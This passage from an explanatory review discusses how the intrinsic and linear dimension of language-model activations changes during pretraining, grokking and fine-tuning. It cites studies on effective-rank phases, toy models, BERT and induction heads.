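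Lee and colleagues tested what each measure responds to by varying how freely the words in their sentences could combine. Each sentence had 12 slots, with 50 possible words per slot. In the freest set, they chose every word independently. In the most constrained set, each choice fixed a group of four words, so a sentence involved only three independent choices. Every word was equally common in both sets.

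In the trained models, the intrinsic and linear dimensions were both higher for the freer sentences. Shuffling the words lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear dimension.

The effect of the sentence set on intrinsic dimension also changed during training. For intact sentences, the difference in dimension between the least and most constrained sets settled at about 25. For shuffled sentences, this difference shrank to a low value at about step 1,000, just before the test scores rose. This contrast between intact and shuffled sentences is better evidence that dimension is linked to language ability than the fall in dimension itself, because it distinguishes meaningful text from shuffled text.

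The group concludes that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. To support this, they also compressed each set of sentences with an ordinary file compressor. In most models, the compressed size correlated almost perfectly with linear dimension and hardly at all with intrinsic dimension.

That contrast is probably too simple. When the words are in order, freer sentences have both a larger compressed size and a higher intrinsic dimension. Shuffling the words increases compressed size but lowers intrinsic dimension, so pooling intact and shuffled sentences can cancel out the positive relationship. Shuffling also changes which words come at or near the end of a sentence, where the researchers took their activations. Intact sentences always end with a job, such as "surgeon", but shuffled ones can end with almost any word.

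Lee and colleagues declined to interpret their participation ratio results because, for intact sentences, the ratio was lower than the TwoNN estimate. A linear space that contains the cloud of activations must have at least as many dimensions as the cloud, but the participation ratio can be lower than both when a few directions account for most of the variance. Readers therefore need to be careful when comparing participation ratios with TwoNN estimates, which they have to do across much of the work on grokking.

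### Three phases of effective rank

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked a linear measure, the effective rank of last-layer activations, for longer. They calculated it at the last token of 15,000 web passages in Pythia and in OLMo-2, another model family with public checkpoints. Effective rank can rise or fall without any change in intrinsic dimension.

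Although the loss fell almost steadily, the effective rank went through three phases:

| Phase | Effective rank | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Falls rapidly | Repetitive output that ignores the context |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Better prediction from short phrases, and rising scores on science questions |
| Compression | Falls again | A sudden rise in scores on trivia questions, while science scores keep improving |

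The pattern appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and also at intermediate layers. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training, so the pattern may not always end after three phases.

The collapse is probably the same event as the early fall that Lee and colleagues found in Pythia, where their linear measure changed at about the same time as the TwoNN estimate. The collapse happened while the learning rate was still being raised from zero, as is usual at the start of pretraining, so the learning rate is a possible cause. In the grokking experiment by Tang and colleagues, the learning rate was constant when the dimension fell.

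Li and colleagues tested whether the models were learning short phrases during the expansion phase by comparing each model's predictions with those of a simple search program. The program finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data, then predicts from the words that followed it there. On the trivia questions, about 89% of these matches were at most five tokens long. Agreement between the Pythia models and the program increased during expansion, peaked near its end, and then stayed level or declined slightly.

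The group calls this agreement "distributional memorization". Knowing which words tend to follow "in front of" also helps with new text, so this differs from memorization in the sense used for grokking. The expansion phase, like the rise in BERT, therefore brought gains on unseen material.

The sudden rise in trivia scores came mostly during compression, which looks more like the pattern in grokking, and Li and colleagues use the word "groks" for it. Unlike in grokking, however, the models had not already learned their training data almost perfectly. The effective rank was also falling over a long period in which many other things improved. Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

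### A different reason for compression

Li and colleagues also built a toy model to find out why effective rank might rise and then fall. It has one linear layer that produces the activations and a second that produces a score for each possible token. The full pattern appeared only when some tokens were more common than others and the activations had fewer coordinates than there were tokens.

The toy model first learns to separate the common tokens. The activations then spread out as its predictions for those tokens become more confident, which raises the effective rank. Later, the model starts to separate the rare tokens. It has no spare directions for them, so it reuses existing ones. The strongest directions grow fastest, so the variance becomes less even and the effective rank falls.

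This explanation doesn't apply to modular addition because neither condition holds. Every answer is equally common, and with p = 97 and activations of 128 coordinates, there are more coordinates than answers. A fall in effective rank during pretraining and a fall in dimension during grokking may therefore have different causes, even if the curves look alike.

Another experiment points to the same difference. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 84% of four-option science questions correctly. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance, its accuracy fell to 23%, about what guessing would give. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, its accuracy was 85%.

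Nanda and colleagues found the reverse in their grokked network, where ten directions carried the rule and the network failed without them. They chose those directions for their role in the rule, not their variance, so the two tests differ. Still, a language model that has gone through compression doesn't rely only on a few dominant directions.

### Where training starts

Whether dimension rises or falls also depends on its starting value. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the activations of tokens within a single document spread out by calculating their participation ratio at each layer. The ratio settled at about 117 in the deeper layers of eight trained models from five families.

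They compared these models with 156 versions that had random weights inside the layers. The activations usually collapsed toward a few directions when the random weights were small and usually spread toward many when the weights were large. The trained models fell between these extremes, so learning to model language could raise this measure from one starting point and lower it from another.

Song and colleagues interpret the training of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as a phase transition. Successive layers pull documents toward the region where trained models settle, but only later in training. This is a change in how the layers act on the activations, not a fall in dimension. The stricter sense of "phase transition" from physics also requires the change to sharpen with size, which can't be tested with one model.

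In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast series of numbers such as sales or temperatures. One copy started from random weights and the other from weights already trained on text.

In the randomly initialized copy, the average effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. At about step 300, the network abruptly began to represent the repeating pattern in a test wave. The fall in rank and the new ability came close together, as in grokking, but without grokking's long delay after the network has fitted its training data.

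The copy that started from text weights learned to forecast sooner and showed no such abrupt change. Its average effective rank fell only from about 50 to 27, and in the middle layers the rank rose. Models can therefore gain the same ability with a large or small fall in dimension, or with a rise in some layers.

Roger and colleagues also kept testing this second copy on ordinary text. As it learned to forecast, the effective rank of its activations on text, a measure of their dimension, fell from about 165 to 25, and its predictions of text got worse. They list only one random seed, so the exact numbers may not be typical, but a fall of 85% is unlikely to be noise.

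### Gradual changes during fine-tuning

*Less is More* also measured intrinsic dimension during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task), using the same method as in its modular addition runs. The changes were gradual, so these experiments can't show what happens at a phase transition, but they do test whether a falling dimension is a sign of progress.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with six different seeds to keep track of what a user wants during a conversation, such as a cheap restaurant for four people on Friday. They scored a turn as correct only if the model had every detail right. Validation accuracy continued to improve, and the mean local dimension continued to fall, after the validation loss reached its minimum at about 7,500 batches, when training might otherwise have been stopped. Both leveled off after roughly 25,000 batches.

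In this case, the dimension was a better guide than the validation loss, and the researchers could calculate it from training data alone. Validation accuracy would have worked equally well if labeled examples were available. The match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because linear schedules like the one they used normally reduce the learning rate toward zero, which would flatten both curves even if they were otherwise unrelated.

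The second experiment trained BERT to recognize seven emotions in dialogue, with four seeds. The mean local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after the first pass through the data, then climbed to about 8 as training continued. During the climb, the validation loss rose substantially, a standard sign of overfitting.

Accuracy results were more mixed. A score that counts each emotion equally improved for about three passes, while one that gives common emotions more weight declined after the second. The model was apparently getting better at rare emotions and worse at common ones. The rising dimension is consistent with the model memorizing rare examples, but it doesn't show whether the model improved overall.

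Together with the BERT pretraining result, this means that intrinsic dimension has risen during both broad improvement and overfitting. A fall isn't a reliable sign of improvement either, since the last-layer dimension of Brown's over-regularized image classifiers kept falling as the classifiers got worse.

*Less is More* also shows that the change in local dimension depends on the test data. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on dialogues about topics such as hotels and trains, its local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on other dialogues from the same collection. On Wikipedia articles and Reddit comments, it changed by at most 0.1.

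### How pretraining differs from grokking

A grokking network trains repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, while language model pretraining usually makes only about one pass through its data. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, for example, trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Nearly every batch is new, so a language model can't have perfect training accuracy for thousands of steps while failing on unseen text.

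BERT is a partial exception, because Chen and colleagues trained it on the same books and Wikipedia articles several times. But its two transitions probably didn't follow a long period of repetition either. Each step used 256 passages of 512 tokens, so training had used about 3.3 billion tokens by step 25,000, which is at most about one pass through the data.

This difference matters because the most plausible explanation for the fall in dimension during grokking is that weight decay removes the remains of memorized answers. Language models memorize some passages, but there is no reason to expect them to lose many memorized answers just as a new ability emerges. Without that loss, a new ability might mostly add features, and dimension could rise.

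A language model also learns many skills at once. If one new skill lowered the local dimension from 15 to 5 on only 1% of the sampled inputs, the mean would fall to just 14.9, and other skills that add dimensions could easily hide the change. The fine-tuning results on dialogues suggest measuring dimension on inputs that require the skill instead of on general text.

Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, would be a good subject for studying dimension changes at abrupt transitions. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", for instance, they make "Curie" more likely the next time "Marie" appears. Chen and colleagues note that these heads form abruptly in models that predict the next token, and are associated with in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the input.

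The early fall in dimension in Pythia might overlap with this change, since induction heads usually form early in training. But Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues did not identify when these heads formed, so we can't tell from their curves what happened to the dimension at that point.

A suitable test would be to train a small language model, save checkpoints every few steps, and give each checkpoint a sequence of random words that repeats partway through the input. Researchers could then measure how well the model predicts the second copy and estimate the intrinsic dimension of its activations on the same input. Because the sequence has no grammar or meaning, other language skills would affect the estimate much less than they do on ordinary text.
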